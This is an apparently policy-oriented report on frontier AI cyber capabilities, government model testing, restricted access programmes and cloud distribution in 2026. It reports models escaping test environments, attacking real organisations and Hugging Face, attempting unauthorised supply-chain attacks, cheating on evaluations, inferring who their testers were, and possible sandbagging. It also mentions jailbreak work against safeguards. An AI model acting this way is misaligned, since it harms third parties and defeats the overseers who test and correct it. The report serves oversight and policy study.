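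UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

The test may also have understated the model's ability. UK AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it neared the cap. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can handle industrial controls.

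### Results on later models

In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July added results for other models. The table shows how often each model finished The Last Ones, with confidence ranges calculated as above.

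| Model | Finished | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Best closed US model in the July report | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

The ranges overlap so much that neighbouring rows could be in the wrong order. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45 per cent chance of finishing, they would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The average number of steps is more informative because it also includes unfinished attempts. By July the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2.

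Other companies caught up with Mythos Preview quickly. On expert-level exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The difference is smaller than the one between Mythos Preview's two published scores, 73 and 68.6 per cent, so it doesn't show which model is better. UK AISI also estimated that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind.

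In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the 4.7-month trend, and UK AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

The tests are getting too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported UK AISI's view that the latest models were starting to exceed the limits of its cyber tests. An average of 28.5 steps out of 32 leaves little room to measure improvement in the next model. UK AISI plans to add monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack, which would make the tests harder and the results more useful to a company judging how serious the threat is.

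In September, UK AISI ran simulations to see whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks that nobody had authorised. These attacks reach a target through software or services that it relies on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than the company's earlier models. A capability test that instructs the model to attack would not have revealed this, and a classifier that screens customers' requests might also miss it, because no customer asked for the attack.

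### Why a test can give the wrong answer

It takes far more testing to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. One success proves that an attack is possible, but after ten failures the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 consecutive failures. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that comes to 30 billion tokens for one simulated network. A government with 30 days and several kinds of attack to test will have to accept weaker evidence.

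Safeguard testing has the same problem, and inventive attackers make it worse. The results depend more on who does the testing and what they try than on how many hours they spend. In a brief trial, UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, whereas the bounty testers found none in all their hours of work.

Testers can also fail to draw out a model's full abilities, a problem known as weak elicitation. They may choose poor tools or instructions, or stop too early. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed how capable models appeared, how hard a task they could solve, and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. An attacker with more money than the testers could therefore find abilities that the test missed. Results may also differ between versions of a model, as the two sets of Mythos Preview results suggest, so a clean result on an early version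 should not count as clearance for the version on sale.

A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In April, UK AISI put an open-source AI agent, OpenClaw, inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A model that can infer this much could perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, UK AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

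Cheating can inflate a model's score. UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it doesn't have, although finding the shortcut may itself be a worrying skill. Testers therefore have to read the record of what the model did as well as its score. These records are long, so UK AISI has released software to help testers read them.

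A test fails most seriously when it affects the outside world. During a routine cyber evaluation by UK AISI, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. In October it described security changes to its test environment and said work remained. Other testers have had trouble too. Khanna's letter cites reports that Kimi K3 escaped a third party's test environment and reached the open internet. In July, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Hugging Face fended them off with some effort.

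These incidents suggest that a model can be dangerous during testing, before it is released. Capability tests instruct the version with the fewest safeguards to carry out attacks, so the test environment needs stronger security than an ordinary product does. A government that wants to test every frontier model has to build that security before it asks for the models.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

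In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the report and described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. On 30 June Senator Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible, pointing out that its findings on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them.

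The pause had at least one exception. CAISI published its joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with UK AISI on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. But the next day Khanna wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's action plan called for such work. Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Otherwise, the Journal's account has good support.

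The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the Trump administration's AI testing framework. The administration agreed to terms with the group in September but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

UK AISI continued to publish, including on American models. For much of the autumn, an American hospital that wanted a government's view of GPT-6 Astra would have done better to consult the British government than its own. Developers' own reports were also available, but the developers had a commercial interest in the models they were assessing.

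### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each embedded outside assessors in the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

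METR can publish its reports on Anthropic without the company's approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Such a delay could push a warning past the launch date. The effect of either company's right to redact will depend on how it uses that right, and the arrangements are too new to judge.

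Embedded assessors can examine things that a pre-release review may miss. Developers use their newest models for their own work before selling them, and Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development. A review shortly before release comes too late to catch problems that arise during that period. Some evidence suggests that inside access helps. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

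Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. METR's position is somewhat weaker, because a bank examiner has legal powers and cannot be removed by the bank, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it assesses. Assessors who want to keep such access have a reason to be tactful, even if nobody edits their reports.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not rely on money from the developers. Government agencies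 would still make the final decision. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the work each organisation does.

The research centres would be well placed to check classified tests, which METR staff without security clearances could not do. They would also add a step to a review that can last only 30 days. They are independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical mistakes in the NSA's tests, but they would be in a weaker position to object if the agency wanted a model for its own operations.

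## Choosing who gets a model first

Whoever runs a restricted release has to decide its purpose, choose and verify partners, limit and monitor their use, and eventually admit more users or end the release. Companies and officials tried three ways of choosing partners in 2026. Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos Preview, OpenAI took applications from security workers who could prove their identity, and the Trump administration approved the first customers for GPT-5.6.

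### Project Glasswing

The purpose of a restricted release should decide who takes part. The organiser needs software maintainers if the goal is to get their software repaired before attackers have a similar model, and a cross-section of ordinary customers if the goal is to learn whether safeguards obstruct legitimate work.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help repair software. On 7 April it named twelve launch partners, counting itself. They included the three big cloud companies, AWS, Microsoft and Google. Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom make devices or chips, while Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell networking or security products. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

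Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per organisation if shared equally. After using the credits, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, four to five times what OpenAI later charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It expected partners to search their own and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and other devices, and run penetration tests (authorised mock attacks).

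On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. The common criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

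That is a sensible test for a repair programme, because one fix by a large vendor protects every customer who installs it. But Anthropic made the estimates itself and declined to name the new partners, as Dastin (2026) reported, though it said they included government organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Without the full list, outsiders cannot check whether it omits organisations that should have access.

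Anthropic had no plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public. In June it offered partners an upgrade to Mythos 5, and in October it announced that they would move to the top tier of a larger programme. Anthropic still runs the programme itself, although it suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work.

### One model, two versions

Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, while the public received Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards. Fable 5 does most work itself but passes tasks such as writing exploits to the older Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests of such skills, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

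This design lets Anthropic change what a customer may do by changing which classifiers apply to the account, without training another model. The disadvantage is that the model behind the public version has the full ability too, and a good enough jailbreak would give users access to it.

### Applying and proving who you are

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) objects to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposes objective criteria such as proof of identity, with as much automation as possible.

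In practice OpenAI still chose who got its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less security work. It went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Proof of an applicant's identity doesn't show whether the owner of a network has agreed to a test. OpenAI relied on monitoring to catch misuse, so it warned of limits for customers who wanted no record kept of their requests.

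In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for general defensive work and Daybreak Red for work such as developing exploits. It tested its models on requests for tasks such as bypassing logins and chaining flaws into an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of the requests under the normal safeguards. With Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer filters, it complied with 2.0 per cent, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0 per cent.

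Those figures, from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), measure whether the models will do a task, not how well they can do it. On ExploitBench, Sol with Daybreak Blue did better than the specialised model under the standard limit of 300 turns. But for this kind of work, approval for Blue alone gave a defender almost no benefit.

### GPT-5.6: the government approves the customers

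OpenAI had shown the White House what GPT-5.6 could do and was discussing its release with officials before the June export controls applied to Anthropic. The White House's science and technology office and its national cyber director's office then asked OpenAI to limit the launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

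Altman told staff about the limited release that day. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. He also wrote that OpenAI had told officials this was not its preferred long-term approach.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with roughly 20 customers, none of whom it named. OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described the government's role more mildly than the memo had. It said the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it had merely sent officials a list. Press accounts agree with the memo that officials approved the customers.

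In the same statement, OpenAI argued that this process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the best route to a wider release within weeks. It held back all three sizes of the model, including the mid-priced Terra, which OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5, a model already on sale. The case for restricting Terra was therefore weaker than for Sol, the most capable of the three.

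During the preview, CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the green light, and late that night OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted". OpenAI had nonetheless kept most customers waiting at the government's request.

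After the launch, Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had been involved. Quartz (2026) reported that reviewers had flagged concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Altman told Axios that the company had made "many changes" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". This is some evidence that the delay was useful, but outsiders can't judge whether the changes fixed a serious weakness unless OpenAI publishes them.

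Critics attacked the episode for different reasons. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, objected that appointees were picking companies with "No law. No process. No oversight." David Sacks objected to the restriction itself, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that it departed from Trump's strategy for winning the AI race. Publishing the criteria would partly address Trahan's objection, but it wouldn't address Sacks's because the restriction would remain.

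OpenAI also staged its next major launch, the September release of GPT-6 Astra. It was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government, received the full cyber capabilities. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the guarded version went first to Daybreak organisations and that paying customers would get it within days.

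### Who was covered and who was left out

Glasswing probably covered the most essential software per partner, since Anthropic chose organisations for the reach of their code. A developer choosing this way will tend to find large, well-known vendors and can more easily miss the maintainer of a small but widely used library. However, Anthropic let open-source maintainers apply through a separate programme and scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. OpenAI's application process could reach a capable researcher unknown to OpenAI, but a water company that never applied got no help. The GPT-5.6 list had no published criterion, and its main purpose was to give officials time for testing, so there is little reason to expect it covered essential software well.

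Independent security researchers had the strongest complaint about Glasswing. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described meeting new restrictions on Anthropic's public models in April, while organisations "hand-selected by Anthropic" used the stronger model. Willison, a software developer also outside the programme, accepted the restriction as "a reasonable trade-off" to give trusted teams more time. The burden was greater for people like Helton, whose work involves simulating attacks.

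Foreign organisations' access depended on both Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic admitted partners in more than 15 countries, but when the government let it restore Mythos 5 in late June, only some US organisations regained access. A foreign hospital supplier could therefore pass Anthropic's checks and still lose the model because of a US order.

Early access was also worth money, because a better model could help security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks improve their products before competitors outside the programme did. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The lead over competitors probably lasted a few months, since OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by late June, but that can be long enough to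 decide which supplier wins a contract.

In August Anthropic began to extend the benefits of Mythos 5 through security products. Companies could run the model inside Anthropic's Claude Security tool, and partners were to build it into their own products. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that this is safer than direct access, because the user receives a patch or an alert and cannot ask the model for an attack. A hospital with no security researchers may prefer that anyway. But it has to buy these patches and alerts from Anthropic or a chosen partner, so wider protection can strengthen the partners' commercial position. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, which would help some projects that could not pay.

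### Leaks of access

Each additional partner gives outsiders another way to get in. If each partner independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking access over some period, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent with 20 partners, 40 per cent with 50 and 87 per cent with 200. With thousands of approved individuals, it is close to certain. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a programme as large as OpenAI's has to limit the damage any one account can do.

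A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, its first day, and used it regularly over the next two weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was a third-party contractor.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through "one of our third-party vendor environments" (Arab News, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). If the users got in that way, stricter vetting of Glasswing partners would not have stopped them. Anthropic needed to check its suppliers as carefully as its customers and to notice unfamiliar users sooner.

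### Were the safeguards ready?

Developers responded to people left out by saying that a general release would have been unsafe. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos Preview. It repeated this on 2 June, adding that a safeguard has to be precise as well as strong.

Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company now felt more confident in its guardrails. Fable 5 did not solve the problem of precision, because its classifiers sent much defensive work to the weaker model along with the attacks. Anthropic could therefore sell everyone the model without its full cyber capability, and still truthfully claim that it had no safe way to give everyone that capability.

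Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is also a great way to build buzz, though he thought the caution was justified in this case. The developer can also still charge partners for access to a restricted model.

OpenAI was more confident in its safeguards. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also described the preview as a way to learn whether the safeguards would obstruct legitimate users. Twenty government-approved customers were a poor sample for that, because they were unlikely to resemble the millions who would use the model next.

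### The rules in December 2026

Both companies now take applications and match access to the applicant's work. The table summarises their tiers for security work.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits |
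| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking code and patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | Daybreak Red work with a specialised model |

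Since April, Anthropic and OpenAI have partly reversed positions on access for individual researchers. An independent researcher with a paid account and a government photo ID can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, its newest restricted model. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. At OpenAI, the same researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue, but GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model there, keeps its standard safeguards in that tier. OpenAI reduces them only in Daybreak Red, which it says individuals cannot apply for.

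Anthropic asks for evidence of competence as well as identity for attack work. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit for finding a publicly recorded flaw or with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either can show a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent redacted report or client reference. Organisations must also attest to background checks and control of their own devices. These requirements are clearer than the basis for Glasswing invitations was, though a new firm may struggle to meet them.

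Customers of approved firms get only limited access. Anthropic requires separate approval before a firm uses the programme to serve clients, who may receive finished work but may not prompt the model. OpenAI bars customer-facing use under Daybreak and refers firms to a separate partner programme. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for that programme, with the partner keeping the model and reviewing the model's findings with the client.

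An applicant can meet the technical requirements and still be refused. In October Anthropic listed other grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. A foreign firm might therefore be refused because of its country's laws. Anthropic also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

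Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target time for a decision. Its published rules do not specify what officials look for or whether they can veto an applicant.

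## Supplying a restricted model through cloud platforms

Many companies buy AI through the cloud platform that already stores their data. A developer that sells a restricted model this way shares control of it with the platform. On some platforms, the developer cannot see what customers do with the model or switch it off without the platform's help.

### Who runs the model on each cloud

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model. In each region (a group of data centres in one area), AWS keeps one account per developer and copies the developer's model and software into that account. Each new region therefore needs another copy of the weights, which AWS must protect. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* lists the model of that name in only one region, northern Virginia.

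Google Cloud offers Claude on Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Google manages the usage limits, billing and data handling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic operates the model, while Microsoft provides sign-in, access controls and billing. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that some smaller Claude models can run on Microsoft's Azure computers, but Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft hosts some other models in the Foundry catalogue and processes their prompts itself. A customer's data can therefore go to different companies depending on the model.

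The table shows the standard arrangements for Fable 5 in late 2026.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Keeps the logs | AWS | Google, which shares them with Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Searches the logs for misuse | AWS | Google and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Manages the customer's account | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
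| Can cut off access directly | AWS | Google | Anthropic or Microsoft |

The safety classifiers work on all three clouds. On Bedrock, they presumably run inside AWS's accounts with the rest of Anthropic's software, so Anthropic would need AWS to install an improved version. On Foundry, Anthropic can install one itself.

The same difference affects how a developer withdraws a model, so Anthropic had to ask AWS to cut off Fable 5 on Bedrock in June. When the export controls ended, Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July, and all three clouds followed soon after, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Foundry customers also had to wait, even though Anthropic runs the model there, so the division of engineering work doesn't fully explain the delay.

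### Accounts, regions and owners

A platform can restrict a model by deciding which accounts may use it. AWS opened Fable 5 to accounts gradually, based partly on how much they already used Bedrock. On Google Cloud, someone with authority to bind the organisation must accept a safety addendum before a project can use Fable, Mythos or OpenAI's recent GPT models. Administrators can prevent their staff from accepting the addendum.

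Foundry customers can access most Claude models with an API key, a string that works for anyone who copies it. For Mythos models, Anthropic tells them to use sign-in tokens, which typically expire after an hour. This reduces the damage from a stolen credential but would not stop a contractor with a valid login.

Region limits control where the computing happens, which helps customers whose data must stay in one country, but they don't control who sends the requests. Restricting Fable 5 to Virginia would not have satisfied the June export-control order, because foreign nationals could still have used a data centre there from abroad or from inside the United States.

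Limits on ownership are harder to check. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused customers that are more than half owned by firms based in China or other places it does not serve, even if the customers themselves operate elsewhere. Checking this requires tracing a company's shareholders, because a billing address and a payment card do not show who owns it.

Users' nationality is even harder to establish, because the platform's customer is usually a company and the order applied to individuals. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish it.

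### Who keeps the prompts

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is meant to catch misuse spread across many exchanges, and the stored records can also show that a thief is using a customer's login. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to the company's later Fable and Mythos models. ("Covered Model" is Anthropic's own category here, separate from the government's covered frontier models.)

Bedrock enforces such rules through a setting the customer controls. At the lowest level, AWS keeps nothing. Higher levels let AWS store prompts, have its staff review them, or share them with the developer. Each model has a minimum level, and Bedrock rejects requests from accounts set below it. A company's security team can therefore block Fable 5 for all employees by forbidding them to raise the setting.

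When Fable 5 launched in June, it required the highest level, which included sharing inference data with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that this destroyed Bedrock's value as a "neutral place between companies and model providers", according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Farris also complained that security teams had no warning, and that changes to the setting were logged separately from ordinary Bedrock activity, where existing alarms would miss them. One healthcare customer had a contract with AWS covering patient data but did not know whether Anthropic would sign a similar one.

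Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's data retention policy, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted a Reddit user who worked with Dutch financial firms as saying that a big Dutch bank did not allow Claude on Foundry because Microsoft offered no European data zone for it.

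By autumn AWS had changed the arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the company now stores Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and reviews it without sharing it with Anthropic. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the traffic that classifiers flag. AWS's Mythos 5 page still told customers to turn on sharing with the developer, although the retention page described that setting as obsolete.

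Keeping the logs at AWS is better for privacy but makes it harder to detect the attacks that Anthropic had cited as its reason for storing data. If an attacker splits an operation between Bedrock and Foundry, AWS has the Bedrock records and Anthropic has the Foundry records, so both may miss the pattern unless they compare their findings.

In September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search them for misuse. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits more than 100 customers, including large US banks, with helping to design it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs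 stay in your cloud* cautions that these were self-selected large buyers. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

Warning the company should work well when a thief has stolen an honest company's login, because the company will want to know, but less well when the company itself is the attacker, because the warning goes to the people responsible. Anthropic can still block requests as they arrive, and it reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement after misuse.

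During the changeover, eligible Bedrock customers can use Fable with no stored logs until 31 December 2026. Until then, Anthropic and AWS cannot search those customers' past traffic for slow attacks.

### FedRAMP and government regions

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by the General Services Administration, lets US agencies reuse security assessments of cloud services instead of each doing its own. In the traditional process, the provider documents its security controls, an independent assessor tests them, and a sponsoring agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A faster route, introduced in 2025, relies more on automated evidence and does not require a sponsoring agency.

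The controls FedRAMP requires, such as encryption, access logs and repairs, depend on whether the harm from a breach would be low, moderate or high. FedRAMP therefore assesses whether a service can be trusted with government data, not how well a model hacks or whether it obeys instructions.

A developer can bring a new model to civil agencies quickly by adding it to a service that already has authorisation. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI did this in August by adding GPT-5.6 to ChatGPT Enterprise. Kelley noted that one of OpenAI's advanced models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. An agency worried about such behaviour needs a separate test of the model, such as CAISI's.

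Authorisation also does not guarantee that agencies may use a model, because the government can ban it for reasons unrelated to the security of the data centres that host it. Claude on Google Cloud supports FedRAMP High, the strictest level, according to SecurityBrief. But during the Pentagon dispute early in 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

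For more sensitive work, AWS and Microsoft run separate government regions. US citizens on US soil operate AWS GovCloud, and Microsoft uses screened staff for Azure Government. Google mostly applies extra restrictions within its ordinary regions. A separate region gives an agency more control over who can access the machines, but the provider has to install and approve each model there, so new models can arrive later than in ordinary regions. Classified military networks are separate from these government regions.

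### Should governments enforce rules through the clouds?

Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held more than 60 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure. A government can supervise three companies more easily than millions of users, and these companies already bill their customers, keep records and can close accounts. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed using cloud providers to secure AI systems, keep records for officials, verify what customers were doing and enforce the rules.

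In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a "know your customer" rule that would have turned part of this idea into law. The rule, modelled on banks' identity checks, would have required US cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the Biden order behind the reporting requirement, but the identity checks rested on a separate order that Trump had signed in 2021.

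The 2024 proposal mainly covered people renting computers to train their own models. By 2026 the urgent question was who could use a finished model. Cloud companies rarely need to know whether a customer is a competent security tester for billing purposes, and developers did most of the checking through their own access programmes.

The June shutdown is evidence against the claim that cloud providers already know their customers well enough. If Anthropic and its distributors could have identified the foreign nationals quickly, they could have kept the model available to Americans. Collecting passport details from every user would fix this problem, but it would create a large store of personal data and would not reveal what users planned to do.

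Verifying customers' activities is more intrusive. A cloud company has to scan prompts, and sometimes have employees read them, on a service that many customers chose because the operator promised not to inspect their prompts. The objections to Fable 5's terms suggest that banks and hospitals would resist a law requiring this monitoring everywhere, or would keep using older models.

Cloud rules also don't cover models that people run elsewhere. A criminal can download an open-weight model and run it on private machines or on chips rented from a small foreign provider. The rules would still protect the strongest closed models, but that protection matters less as open models improve.

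Making the large cloud providers enforcers would also give them more power over developers they compete with. Google's terms show how a conflict of interest could arise. For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), its own model with fewer limits on security work, Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review by default, but its employees may assess flagged prompts to Anthropic's and OpenAI's advanced models. The difference may be due to the developers' own demands, since Anthropic requires monitoring. Still, a bank that wants privacy has a reason to choose Google's model.

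Governments should probably use cloud providers for jobs they do well, such as confirming that a business exists, limiting where a model runs and closing an account quickly. Deciding whether a customer has a good reason to write exploits requires people who understand the work.

### Amazon's many roles

Anthropic announced in 2026 that Amazon was investing another $5 billion, on top of $8 billion earlier, and might add up to $20 billion more. According to Amazon, Anthropic committed in return for computing capacity to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years, almost eight times what Amazon had invested. Grogan argues that such deals remove a normal check on spending, because investors usually want a company to keep its computing costs down, but Amazon earns money from them.

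Amazon also distributes Claude to more than 100,000 customers and used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own software. It competes with Anthropic through its Nova models and sells OpenAI's models on Bedrock. In June, Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

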